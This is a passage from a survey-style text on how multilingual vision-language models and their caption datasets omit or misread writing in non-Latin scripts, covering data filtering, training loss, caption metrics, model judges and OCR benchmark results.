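For MetaCLIP 2, Chuang and colleagues dropped CLIP scoring and instead compiled lists of concepts in more than 300 languages, mainly from Wikipedia. Software detects each caption's language and searches the caption for entries from that language's list. A Georgian caption containing აფთიაქი would presumably match an entry in the Georgian list.

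The software then thins out captions that match common concepts, but keeps every caption that matches a rare one. If a concept has more matches than a threshold t, the software selects each matching caption for that concept with probability t divided by the number of matches. For example, if t is 20,000 and a concept has 40,000 matches, the probability is one-half. Chuang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, because a single threshold would suit English but distort the selection in languages with fewer captions.

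Their largest model scored 81.3 percent on ImageNet, against 80.5 percent for the same model trained only on English, but adding other languages lowered a smaller model's English score. The approach also fits the advice of Ye and colleagues, who recommend learning from captions written by native speakers because translated English captions leave out some of what native speakers mention.

This method selects captions without an English-trained filter, but it also doesn't check them against the image. If somebody mistakenly captions the pharmacy "bakery" in Georgian, the word matches an entry and the caption can stay. Chuang and colleagues rely on the amount of data and the balance of concepts to make up for such errors, and their scores suggest that this works well on average.

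Wang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for unfiltered data. Seven languages, among them Bengali, Hebrew and Telugu, together made up 0.8 percent of their image-caption pairs. The researchers raised each language's share to 1 percent by showing its pairs to the model more often. Results improved considerably in those languages and worsened slightly in the more common ones.

The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still lists removing captions that aren't in a target language as a typical cleaning step. Chuang and colleagues note that 90 percent of the training data for SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder from Google, is in English.

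Some projects meant to help other languages also use English-trained encoders. *VLURes* (2025) tests how well models understand images and text in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. To pair each article with a picture, its creators used a CLIP model of the same type as the one in Hong and colleagues' audit, discarded images with a similarity below 0.15 and kept the highest-scoring one. If the encoder handles Urdu as poorly as OpenAI's smaller model handled Persian, which uses the same script, the picture it selects for an Urdu article may have little to do with the text.

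## Training and scoring models on misread captions

Developers train models on the captions that remain after filtering, including some with misreadings. A small calculation shows how a model can then repeat a misreading in its own descriptions. When the captions used in a test have the same gaps, a model that describes a sign correctly can also score worse than one that ignores it.

### Five captions of one poster

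Training a captioning model to predict each next word means lowering a number called the loss:

loss = −log p(w₁) − log p(w₂) − … − log p(w_T)

Here w₁ to w_T are the words of the caption, where w_T is an end marker, and p is the probability the model assigns to each word, given the photograph and the earlier words. A word adds nothing to the loss when its probability is 1 and a lot when its probability is near 0.

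Suppose five annotators describe a photograph of an Iron Man poster with clear Arabic writing:

- Three write "An Iron Man poster on a wall".
- One writes "An Iron Man poster on a wall with scribbles".
- One writes "An Iron Man poster on a wall with Arabic writing".

The captions agree up to "wall", so the model can give each of those words a probability close to 1. Three captions end there, and the next word in the other two is "with". The loss at this step is lowest when the model gives the end marker a probability of 3/5 and "with" 2/5. After "with", the loss is lowest when "scribbles" and "Arabic" get 1/2 each. Multiplying the probabilities in each caption gives about 3/5 for the caption that doesn't mention the writing and 1/5 for each of the other two.

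Treating each caption as a single choice gives the same result. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the three captions, the total loss is −(3 log a + log b + log c). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one caption to another must leave the loss unchanged, so 3/a = 1/b = 1/c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a is 3/5, and the loss with natural logarithms is 4.75. A model that named the Arabic 98 percent of the time and gave the other two captions 1 percent each would have a loss of 18.44, so further training on these five captions would make it worse at describing the poster.

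Some models always output the most likely next word. After "wall", the most likely next word is the end marker, so these models always leave out the writing, even though two of the five annotators mentioned it. A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities would, on average, describe the writing as Arabic in one caption out of five and as scribbles in another.

The example assumes that training reaches the minimum, that the model is flexible enough to fit these probabilities, that all five captions count equally, and that no other data affects the model's output for this photograph. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a real model learns from millions of pictures. If readers of Arabic captioned many of them, the model may recognise the letters on the poster. Even for this one photograph, three more captions naming the Arabic would make that the most likely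 description, with a probability of 4/8, against 3/8 for descriptions that leave the writing out.

A model also trained on Arabic transcriptions may read the poster correctly when a user asks what it says, but still leave the writing out of an ordinary caption. The three short captions contain nothing false, so they mainly teach the model to end a caption without mentioning the writing. "Scribbles" is a worse error for training because it attaches a wrong word to the letters.

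A CLIP-style model only has to pick out a photograph's own caption from the others in the training batch, and "An Iron Man poster on a wall" is usually specific enough. Unless the batch contains another Iron Man poster, the model gains little from encoding the letters.

### Evidence from other omissions

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied whether models are weak at describing what captions leave out. They looked at four things people seldom mention in captions: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after the scene. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION's English collection contain a spatial relation that the picture shows. In multiple-choice tests of these four skills, open-source models scored on average 54 percentage points below people.

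Larger models and more data did not close the gap, but different instructions to annotators helped. Annotators describing the same COCO photographs mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often under the instructions for two newer datasets as under COCO's own. Kamath and colleagues also collected captions with their own instructions, and training on them improved a model's results. This is better evidence that captions affect a model's skills than the match between what captions rarely mention and what models do badly, since models might be bad at counting for other reasons.

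Captions from more languages could help with signs in unfamiliar scripts, even though Kamath and colleagues found that adding translated captions from other languages did not help with counting. Hardly anyone counts the cats in a photograph without being asked, whatever their language, but people who read Arabic can supply what an English speaker leaves out when describing the poster.

### What translation cannot add

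Models for other languages that rely on translated English captions inherit whatever those captions leave out. Developers can translate the captions before training, or train a model in English and translate its output. Li and colleagues, who collected the Chinese captions mentioned earlier, got better results by translating first, which also requires no new annotators.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that translation of either kind can capture only what the original annotators knew. Even a perfect Dutch translation of "unusual looking vehicle", for instance, would give Dutch users a vague phrase for a street organ, which they could name at once. Translating the poster's caption into Arabic turns "scribbles" into خربشات, so an Arabic speaker gets a fluent description that calls legible Arabic writing scribbles.

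A human translator could correct a misread caption, but only by looking at the photograph. Buettner and Kovashka (2024) report in *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training* that the professionals who translated Flickr30K captions into German worked from the text alone. Van Miltenburg notes in his list of datasets that annotators who correct machine translations in other projects sometimes replace the sentence altogether. If those annotators can see the photograph, some datasets classed as translated may contain a little local knowledge.

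Buettner and Kovashka measured how much the choice of training captions affects a model's performance in German. They trained a multilingual version of CLIP on several sets of captions and tested how well it matched photographs with captions by native German speakers. Their measure, mean recall, averages how often the right match is in the top one, top five and top ten results, both when searching for captions by photograph and for photographs by caption.

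| Captions used for training | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| English, machine-translated into German | 33.4 |
| English, professionally translated into German | 36.8 |
| Written in German by native speakers | 38.4 |

Professional translation closes most of the gap between machine-translated and native captions. Buettner and Kovashka attribute the remaining 1.6 points to differences in how English and German speakers perceive pictures. Some of the remaining gap could also come from style. The same group of 185 German speakers wrote both the test captions and the native training captions, and the English captions mention objects about 50 percent more often than the German ones. A model trained on native captions would therefore have an advantage on this test even if the English and German speakers had recognised the same things.

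### Captions rewritten by models

A model that is given the photograph might add details that are missing from a translated caption. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) used a vision-language model to rewrite English captions before translating them into Japanese or German. For each photograph, they searched a reference set of 9,666 images for the most similar one and showed the model how an English speaker and a native speaker of the target language had described it. The model then made similar changes to the photograph's English caption.

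In their example, an English speaker wrote that a person was riding a snowboard down a hill, while a Japanese speaker mentioned the person's blue clothing. Given a photograph of a skier, the model added a red hat to the caption. The researchers translated the rewritten captions and mixed them with the translated originals during training. They also tried simple paraphrases, and rewrites based on the photograph but without an example from a native speaker.

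| Training captions | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated English | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| The same, plus paraphrases | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus rewrites without a native example | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| The same, plus rewrites guided by a native example | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Written by native speakers | 44.7 | 38.8 |

The scores are again mean recall, but the training settings differ from the earlier study's. Guided rewriting raised the Japanese score by 2.7 points. Combining all three kinds of rewrite raised it by 3.5 points, a little over half the gap to native captions. In German, guided rewriting matched native captions, helped by twice as many captions per photograph.

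Buettner and colleagues also tested cases where a model trained on native captions had the right answer in its top ten results and a model trained on translations did not. On these cases, guided rewriting scored 15.1 in Japanese and 13.9 in German, 3.7 and 4.7 points better than paraphrasing. Training on native captions scored 58.9 and 55.0. The comparison favours native captions, because the cases were chosen from those where native captions had succeeded, but it suggests that rewriting recovers only a small part of what translation loses.

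These gains are in matching photographs to captions, and a model that gets better at matching signs does not necessarily describe them better. Buettner and colleagues want models to learn, among other differences, that Japanese speakers may use a more abstract phrase such as "red sign". In one example they show, their method helped a model match a photograph of a New York sign to an outsider's description of it. A search engine should understand such descriptions, but a model that writes captions would learn to describe an English sign as vaguely as some English speakers describe a Georgian one.

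Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, used a stricter rule when they had a model rewrite spoken English descriptions of photographs in five European languages, producing 655,772 captions. The model could use the photograph to check or clarify what the speaker had said, but not to add anything new. This rule keeps the model from inventing details, but it also leaves out of the caption any sign the speaker didn't mention.

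The rule does allow corrections. One original description gave the words on a worker's shirt as "Haussmann Supply", and the rewritten French caption corrects this to "HOSMER SUPPLY". Baiamonte and colleagues blame the error on the transcription of the recording, so the speaker may have read the shirt correctly. If a speaker called the writing on the Iron Man poster scribbles, the model could presumably change this to Arabic if it recognised the script. It could not add the Arabic if the speaker had mentioned only Iron Man.

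When rewriting captions, the model also tended to drop secondary details, so the English captions were 30 to 40 percent shorter on average. A shop sign is often a secondary detail. All five languages use the Latin alphabet, so the project offers no direct evidence about other scripts.

### How a correct caption loses points

Researchers often score a model's caption by comparing it with reference captions, which are human descriptions of the same photograph. The simplest comparison counts shared words. Clipped unigram precision is the number of matching words divided by the number of words in the model's caption, with each distinct word counted at most as many times as it appears in any single reference. If "wall" appears just once in the references, the caption "wall wall wall wall" scores 1/4, whereas it would score 1 without clipping.

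Suppose that these three references describe the Iron Man poster, all of them by people who ignored the Arabic:

- "a poster of iron man on a wall"
- "an iron man poster hangs on the wall"
- "a poster on a wall in an empty room"

| Model's caption | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| an iron man poster on a wall | 7 of 7 | 1.00 |
| an iron man poster with arabic writing on a wall | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
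| an iron man poster with messy scribbles on a wall | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |

The caption that names the Arabic loses 30 percent because it is more informative, and scores no higher than the one that gets the writing wrong. The loss is bigger under BLEU, a metric captioning researchers took from machine translation, because it also counts runs of two, three and four words. All six pairs of neighbouring words in the first caption appear in the references, but only five of the nine pairs in the second do.

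If a fourth annotator adds "an iron man poster with scribbles on it", the correct caption's score rises to 0.80 and the mistaken one's to 0.90. The metric is working as designed, since it measures agreement with the references without using the photograph. It would also penalise any other detail the annotators left out, such as the colour of the wall.

*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a metric that gives more weight to rare words. To weight a word, the metric divides the number of images in the dataset by the number whose references contain that word, then takes the logarithm. It represents each caption as a list of weighted word counts, computes the cosine similarity (which CLIP filters also use) between the model's caption and each reference, and averages the results. It repeats this process for runs of two, three and four words.

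A simplified example with three words shows the effect of the weighting. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, "wall" appears in the references for 1,000 images, "poster" for 100 and "Arabic" for 10. With base-10 logarithms, their weights are 1, 2 and 3. A reference with "poster" and "wall" becomes the list (2, 1, 0), in the order "poster", "wall", "Arabic", and a caption that also has "Arabic" becomes (2, 1, 3). Their similarity is 5/√70, or about 0.60. With equal weights, it would be about 0.82, so adding "Arabic" lowers the similarity more because the word is rare.

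The weighting works the other way when a reference names the Arabic. A caption that also names it scores 1.00, and one that leaves it out scores 0.60. The result depends on how many of the references come from people who recognised the script.

| References that name the Arabic | Caption that names it | Caption that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

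One well-informed annotator in five is therefore not enough. For COCO's public evaluation server, Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D, a variant that adds clipping and a penalty for captions whose length differs from the references'. A caption that mentions a sign can then lose points a second time because it is a few words longer.

### Models as judges

Metrics that count words miss a lot, so researchers increasingly use a vision-language model as the judge instead. A judge that sees the photograph could recognize the Arabic and accept a caption that mentions it. Researchers usually validate such judges by checking that they agree with people, so the validation depends on whether those people can read the script.

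*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 626 AI-generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half associated with the United States and half with mainland China. Each came with a question that people in the two countries might answer differently. For instance, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China see it as fresh and reliable. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

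Annotators within each group mostly agreed with one another, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups agreed on which culture a picture belonged to, so a failure to recognize the culture doesn't explain the difference in ratings.

Lee and colleagues then had six models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rate the same pictures with prompts in English and Chinese. The models' ratings differed by an average of 1.37 points from the American group's and 1.03 from the Chinese group's. Most of the difference came from the Chinese pictures, where the averages were 1.83 and 0.94. On American pictures, the models were slightly closer to the Americans.

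This is partly because the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. The Chinese annotators tended to rate the disputed Chinese pictures higher, so avoiding low ratings brings a model's ratings closer to theirs, even if its ratings don't reflect the same preferences. Telling a model to answer as an American helped somewhat, but showing it five rated examples did not, even when Americans had rated them.

The study covers two countries and ten annotators, and it bears on script only indirectly. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose questions without a right answer, while the wording of a sign is a matter of fact. They did not test whether the models or the annotators could read anything. Their main recommendation, to report a judge's agreement with each group separately, would still be useful for signs. If a judge accepts "a pharmacy" as a caption for the Tbilisi street, people who cannot read Georgian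 may mark the word as an unsupported guess, while people who can will mark it as correct. Averaging the judge's agreement with the two groups would make a good judge look mediocre. With signs, though, the verdict of people who can read the script should count for more, whereas no group's opinion about convenience-store food should.

A caption's language can also mislead a model judging it. In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) showed models a picture with one correct and one incorrect caption, each in a different language. The captions differed in a single detail, such as whether a man was feeding an elephant or a giraffe. Averaged over twelve models, wrong choices favoured English over each of the other 13 languages. This preference was strongest over Azerbaijani, even though Azerbaijani uses Latin letters. Gemma 3 also tended to reject captions in non-Latin scripts, while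 Qwen 3 showed almost no language preference.

Manea and colleagues did not test writing inside the pictures, but a judge with Gemma 3's preferences might choose a wrong English caption of the Tbilisi street over a Georgian one that correctly calls the shop a pharmacy. Lee and colleagues point out that developers use such verdicts to train the next model. That model can then learn the judge's preferences.

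### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have traced misread script from captions into a model's output. To do this, researchers would have to change how the captions treat unfamiliar writing, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models.

Some experiments come fairly close to testing the effect of misread captions. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand (Correct) Captions* (2025) describes a project in which software corrected 16.1 percent of the captions used to train translation systems for four languages. Translations mostly improved, though the Odia ones got slightly worse on one test. Fixing a minority of captions can therefore change what a system produces, but the errors were not specifically misread scripts, and the systems translated captions rather than writing them.

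In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of data and tested how well they read large labels on computer-made charts, in several scripts. The table gives the percentage of labels the models read correctly.

| Training | English | Other Latin-script languages | Languages in other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No captioning stage | 33.4 | 12.8 | 0.1 |
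| With detailed captions | 41.8 | 23.1 | 0.2 |
| With captions and multilingual OCR data, image encoder fixed | 47.2 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| The same, image encoder also trained | 53.8 | 41.8 | 7.1 |
| The same, with more OCR data for other scripts | 54.6 | 41.0 | 9.9 |

Captions improved reading in Latin script but did almost nothing for the other scripts. Geigle and colleagues think the improvement came from captions that mention the text in a picture. If so, captions that mention only Latin text would produce this pattern. But they did not vary what the captions said about other scripts, and the image encoder may have been unable to tell the characters apart. Training the encoder as well raised the score in the other scripts from 3.5 to 7.1 percent, which suggests that the encoder was at least part of the problem.

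A direct test could start with several thousand photographs of clear signs in Georgian, Thai and Arabic, plus a matching set with English signs. People who read each script would write accurate captions, and researchers would edit them into several versions.

| Version | Caption of the Tbilisi street |
|---|---|
| Sign left out | A woman in a red coat walks past a shop |
| Sign left out, other detail added | A woman in a red coat walks past a shop with a grey door |
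| Sign misidentified | A woman in a red coat walks past a shop with scribbles above the door |
| Script named | A woman in a red coat walks past a shop with a Georgian sign |
| Sign read | A woman in a red coat walks past a pharmacy with a Georgian sign |

The caption with the grey door is included because training on longer captions might by itself improve a model. The researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each version, repeat the training several times to allow for chance, and then test every copy on new photographs. They should ask each copy for a caption, and also ask whether there is any writing in the picture, which script it is in and what it says. If a model leaves out a sign but answers these questions correctly, it has learned to omit writing that it can recognize, whereas a model that answers "no" has failed to recognize the writing.

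If captions are the cause, the copies trained on "scribbles" should call new Georgian signs scribbles more often than the other copies do. If every copy fails equally, the cause is probably the image encoder or a lack of OCR data. Mixing the caption versions in different proportions would show whether one misreading in five has a noticeable effect. Testing each copy on a script missing from its training photographs, such as Khmer, would show whether an error learned from one script extends to another.

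The result would apply only to captions added at this stage, because the encoder and the language model would already have learned from other data, including other people's misreadings. But the experiment doesn't have to be large, since Buettner and Kovashka found measurable differences between translated and native captions after training on 9,666 photographs.

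## What models do with scripts they cannot read

Several teams have measured what models write when an image contains a script they handle badly. Most ask for a transcription, so the model can't skip the writing as an unimportant detail the way a caption writer can. The model often returns clean text that isn't in the image, with no sign of uncertainty.

### How GlotOCR Bench scores a transcription

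The widest of these tests, *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026), uses images of 16,375 sentences in 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode, the standard that gives each character a numeric code. Latin script has 4,000 sentences, and each of the others has between 1 and 400. The researchers made the images from real text and fonts in Google's public collection, and inspected ten per script. They then asked 14 systems to transcribe the text without comment. Some are general-purpose VLMs, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, and others, such as dots.ocr, are VLMs built for OCR.

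The basic measure is the character error rate (CER):

CER = (S + D + I) / N, up to a maximum of 1

N is the number of characters in the correct text, S is the number the model got wrong, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. Kargaran and colleagues ignore spaces, score four versions of each output, including one with the characters reversed, and keep the best score.

They build their main score, Acc@5, on this rate. It is the share of sentences with a CER of at most 5 percent. Script accuracy is the share of outputs in the right script, whether or not the letters are correct. Suppose a model transcribes three Georgian sentences of 40 letters each:

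| Output | Errors | CER | Passes Acc@5 | Right script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian text with 2 wrong letters | 2 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Georgian text with 3 wrong letters and 1 missing | 4 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 50 Thai characters | 40 wrong, 10 extra | 100% (capped from 125%) | No | No |

Acc@5 is one in three, or 33 percent, and script accuracy is 67 percent. Acc@5 penalizes errors in short texts heavily. One wrong letter in აფთიაქი, the sign on the Tbilisi pharmacy, gives a CER of 1/7, or 14 percent, so the whole sign counts as a failure.

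### Which scripts the models read

The table gives Acc@5 for eight of the 14 systems. The middle column shows the average across nine scripts that are fairly common on the web: Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

| System | Latin | Nine mid-resource scripts | The other 148 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.mocr | 93.1% | 78.1% | 7.7% |
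| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3% | 73.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% |

The 7.7 percent in the last column is an average over scripts, and hardly any single script has a score near it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed on 99 percent of the Tamil sentences, 98 percent of the Gujarati and 97 percent of the Armenian. It scored above zero on 18 of the 148 scripts and zero on the other 130.

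Many of those 130 are ancient scripts, such as Linear B and cuneiform, that do not appear on shopfronts. Others are in use today, including Cherokee, N'Ko in West Africa, and Thaana, the script of the Maldives. Results for a few widely used scripts fall in between. Gemini's pass rate was 32 percent on the Burmese sentences, 28 percent on the Khmer and 19 percent on those in Ethiopic script.

The choice of model can matter as much as the script. On Georgian, dots.ocr and dots.mocr each scored 97 percent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 89, HunyuanOCR 88, LightOnOCR-2 36, Qwen3-VL-8B 17 and GPT-4.1 8. The other seven systems read at most one sentence in a hundred well enough to pass.

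Kargaran and colleagues conclude that performance broadly follows how much of a script was in a model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on very large amounts of data. This is probably right, but they compared groups of scripts sorted by how common they are on the web and did not measure any model's training data. The match is also loose, since Gemini did far better on Gujarati, which is in the rare group, than on Hebrew (61 percent) or Arabic (59 percent), which are in the middle group. Gemini's Arabic output was almost always in Arabic script, and the researchers attribute the errors to letters that look alike, optional vowel marks and the variety of languages that use the script.

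All of these scores come from clean images. When the researchers made the images look like worn, badly scanned paper, the six best systems all did worse.

### Gujarati in, Devanagari out

Script substitution occurs when a model transcribes writing in one script using characters from another script that it handles better. Kargaran and colleagues call this cross-script hallucination. They used software to detect the main script of every output and sorted the outputs into four groups.

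| System | Right script | Wrong script | Empty | No identifiable script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 15.8% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 6.5% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.6% | 72.1% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 70.2% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| olmOCR-2 | 14.4% | 81.7% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 12.5% | 68.4% | 6.0% | 13.1% |

Outputs with no identifiable script are mostly strings of digits or repeated punctuation. The percentages weight every script equally, so they mainly reflect rare and ancient scripts and don't mean that a model gets the script wrong on seven street signs out of ten.

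One of the researchers' main examples is Gujarati transcribed in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The two scripts are closely related, and most of their letters correspond one to one. The Gujarati word દવા ("medicine") would become दवा, which sounds the same and also means "medicine" in Hindi. The CER is still 100 percent, because each of the three characters has a different code. A Hindi speaker looking for a pharmacy could use this transcription, but a database search for the Gujarati word would miss it. Kargaran and colleagues don't report how often a substitution preserves the sound.

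Not every model makes this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1, olmOCR-2 and dots.ocr answered in Gujarati script for all 100 Gujarati sentences. Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 46 and GLM-OCR for none.

Other substitutions also stayed within a family of scripts, such as Coptic returned as Greek and Syriac as Arabic. Some crossed families. Ogham, an early medieval Irish script made of strokes along a line, came back mostly as Latin letters. For Georgian, the most common wrong script was Thai, which is unrelated but also has rounded letters. The imaginary annotator made the same mistake with the Tbilisi sign.

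A likely explanation is that VLMs write a transcription one piece at a time, as they do a caption. If the shapes in the image don't clearly match any Gujarati letter, a similar Devanagari letter that was common in training can get the highest probability. Once the first word is in Devanagari, more Devanagari becomes even more probable, because few texts switch scripts mid-sentence.

The high rate for dots.ocr in the "empty" column shows that a model can return nothing instead. But the task gave models little opportunity to report that they couldn't read a script. The instructions ruled out comments, and the software would have counted an English reply such as "I can't read this script" as Latin text, and therefore as a substitution. Kargaran and colleagues don't mention checking for such replies. Annotators who must submit a fluent sentence to get paid are in a similar position.

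### The right script with the wrong words

GPT-4.1 answered in Khmer script for every Khmer sentence, but none of its answers passed Acc@5. It did the same with Ethiopic, and with Armenian it passed on one sentence in a hundred. These errors are harder to catch than an answer written in Devanagari instead of Gujarati, because someone who can't read Khmer can compare the general look of two lines of text but probably won't notice that the words are wrong.

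Telling the model which script an image contains doesn't help much either. Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the name of the language, the name of the script and a list of the exact characters in the image. Across 149 scripts, Acc@5 rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with no change for 125 of them. Chinese improved by more than 20 points, presumably because the list narrowed thousands of possible characters down to a few dozen.

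A model can also recognise the script but get the language wrong. Kazakh is a good test of this because people write it in Cyrillic, Latin or Arabic script, depending on where they live. *KazakhOCR* (Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran, 2026) tested three fairly small models on specially made images of Kazakh text, 200 in each script.

| Model | Named Kazakh: Arabic script | Named Kazakh: Latin script | Named Kazakh: Cyrillic script | CER in Arabic script |
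|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.0% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 13.5% | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The models usually took Kazakh in Arabic script for Arabic, Farsi or Kurdish. Qwen recognised Kazakh almost perfectly in two other scripts but almost never in Arabic script, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of Kazakh. It evidently inferred the language from the script, like an annotator who labels an Urdu sign "Arabic". Someone who knew the script well could have done better from the letters alone, since Kazakh uses some that Arabic doesn't have.

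Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, had a character error rate of 15.0 percent on the same Arabic-script images, less than half of Qwen's. The comparison favors Tesseract slightly, because the researchers chose its Arabic-script version in advance. The images were also artificial, and the Latin text was converted from Cyrillic by computer, so the study is better evidence of the models' weaknesses than of their accuracy on Kazakh shop signs.

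### Telling reading from guessing

A correct transcription doesn't prove that a model read every letter. If a sign says PHARMACY, a model that makes out only PHAR and guesses the rest is still scored as correct. If the sign is misprinted as PHRAMACY, a model that copies the letters will reproduce the misprint, while one that relies on familiar words may correct it.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Ancient Greek and Arabic. They compared five VLMs with two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, which convert a line of print to characters without composing text as a language model does. They scrambled the letters of each sentence but kept the word lengths, rendered the result as an image, and counted any departure from the scrambled text as an error. The table shows how much the median CER rose compared with normal text.

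| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | +2.79 points | +2.53 points |
| Tesseract | +6.05 | +5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +12.61 | +14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +12.62 | +23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +17.09 | +11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +16.85 | +10.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +42.45 | +26.24 |

Shuffling letters hurt even the least affected VLM more than either traditional program, in both languages. Shuffling whole words made little difference, at most 1.65 points for any VLM. The models therefore seem to depend much more on familiar spellings than on familiar sentences.

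There are two reasons for caution. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so scrambling them also changes how the text looks, although Karamolegkou and colleagues found that these changes didn't consistently explain the errors. A model might also misread strange letter sequences without "correcting" them to real words, which would produce the same rise in errors.

To look into this, the researchers measured how much each piece of a model's output depended on the image:

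image gain = log p(piece, given image and prompt) − log p(piece, given prompt only)

With or without the image, the model has the text it has written so far. If it gives a word a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.3 without it, the gain in log probability is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability is 0.6 either way, the gain is 0 and the image contributed nothing.

In Greek, the results differed by model. For olmOCR-2-7B, the image gain was lower when the model replaced one word with another than when it made small slips such as a wrong accent, which is consistent with guessing from context. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image gain was higher for word replacements than for small slips, so the model was using the image even when it wrote the wrong word. Qwen3-VL-2B, which had the largest rise in errors on scrambled text, showed no clear difference between the two kinds of error. Guessing therefore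 describes some of these errors but does not explain them in general.

On real scanned books, neither VLMs nor traditional programs were consistently more accurate. Kraken, which its developers had trained on similar books, did best in Arabic and tied with LightOnOCR-1B in Greek, while Tesseract did worse than most of the VLMs. But VLMs were more likely to misread an Arabic word as another real word, doing so in 44.5 percent of their errors, compared with 21.9 percent for Kraken and 34.3 percent for Tesseract. Spelling checkers usually miss such errors, though they catch nonsense words.

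All five VLMs also switched to Latin letters on 0.1 to 2.7 percent of Arabic lines. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to prevent such switches by blocking every character outside the target script, but this raised the median CER in Greek by 12 to 75 points. In Arabic it changed little for four models and ruined the output of DeepSeek-OCR. A partial explanation for the Greek result is that models store text as chunks of several characters, and few of these chunks are Greek. Qwen3-VL-2B had only 769 usable chunks left for Greek, compared with 4,197 for Arabic.

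### Photographs and old print

Signs in photographs have glare, odd angles and decorative lettering. The most recent scores for real photographs come from *All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2026). They tested models on 10,899 images of scene text in ten scripts, drawn partly from the MLT-2019 dataset. The table shows how often four of the models transcribed an image without error.

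| Script | Qwen3.5-9B | HunyuanOCR | PaddleOCR-VL | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92.3% | 92.3% | 87.4% | 72.3% |
| Latin | 88.0% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 62.9% | 52.7% | 23.4% | 0.3% |
| Arabic | 62.1% | 36.2% | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| Thai | 38.8% | 35.3% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Tibetan | 16.9% | 29.8% | 68.5% | 0.0% |

The scripts rank in much the same order as on rendered text, except that PaddleOCR-VL does surprisingly well on Tibetan. The scoring exaggerates some of the gaps. Qwen3.5-9B transcribed few Tibetan images perfectly, but it scored 0.74 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct text, so many of its answers were close.

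Ye and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, mainly on artificial images, a million for each script. It averaged 82.1 percent over the ten scripts, against 63.8 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. When they trained the best existing design on the same data, it came within 1.3 points of their model. This is good evidence that the low scores on Thai and Tibetan signs are largely due to a shortage of training examples, since more data would not have helped so much if the letters themselves were the obstacle.

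The Japanese test JaWildText measures how well models read signs separately from how well they answer questions about them. Maeda and Okazaki asked 14 models questions about crowded signboards, posters and packages, and also had each model transcribe all the text it could find. They counted a wrong answer as a recognition error if the transcription lacked the words needed for the answer. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 62 percent of the questions correctly. InternVL3.5-38B scored 44 percent and Gemma3-27B 37 percent. Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B, which had Japanese-centred training, matched InternVL3.5-38B at less than a tenth of its size.

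Recognition errors accounted for 57 percent of Gemma3-27B's answers but 14 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Another 24 percent of Qwen's answers were either in the wrong format or wrong even though the model had transcribed the necessary words. Maeda and Okazaki call recognition the main bottleneck, which is true of most of the models they tested but not of the best one.

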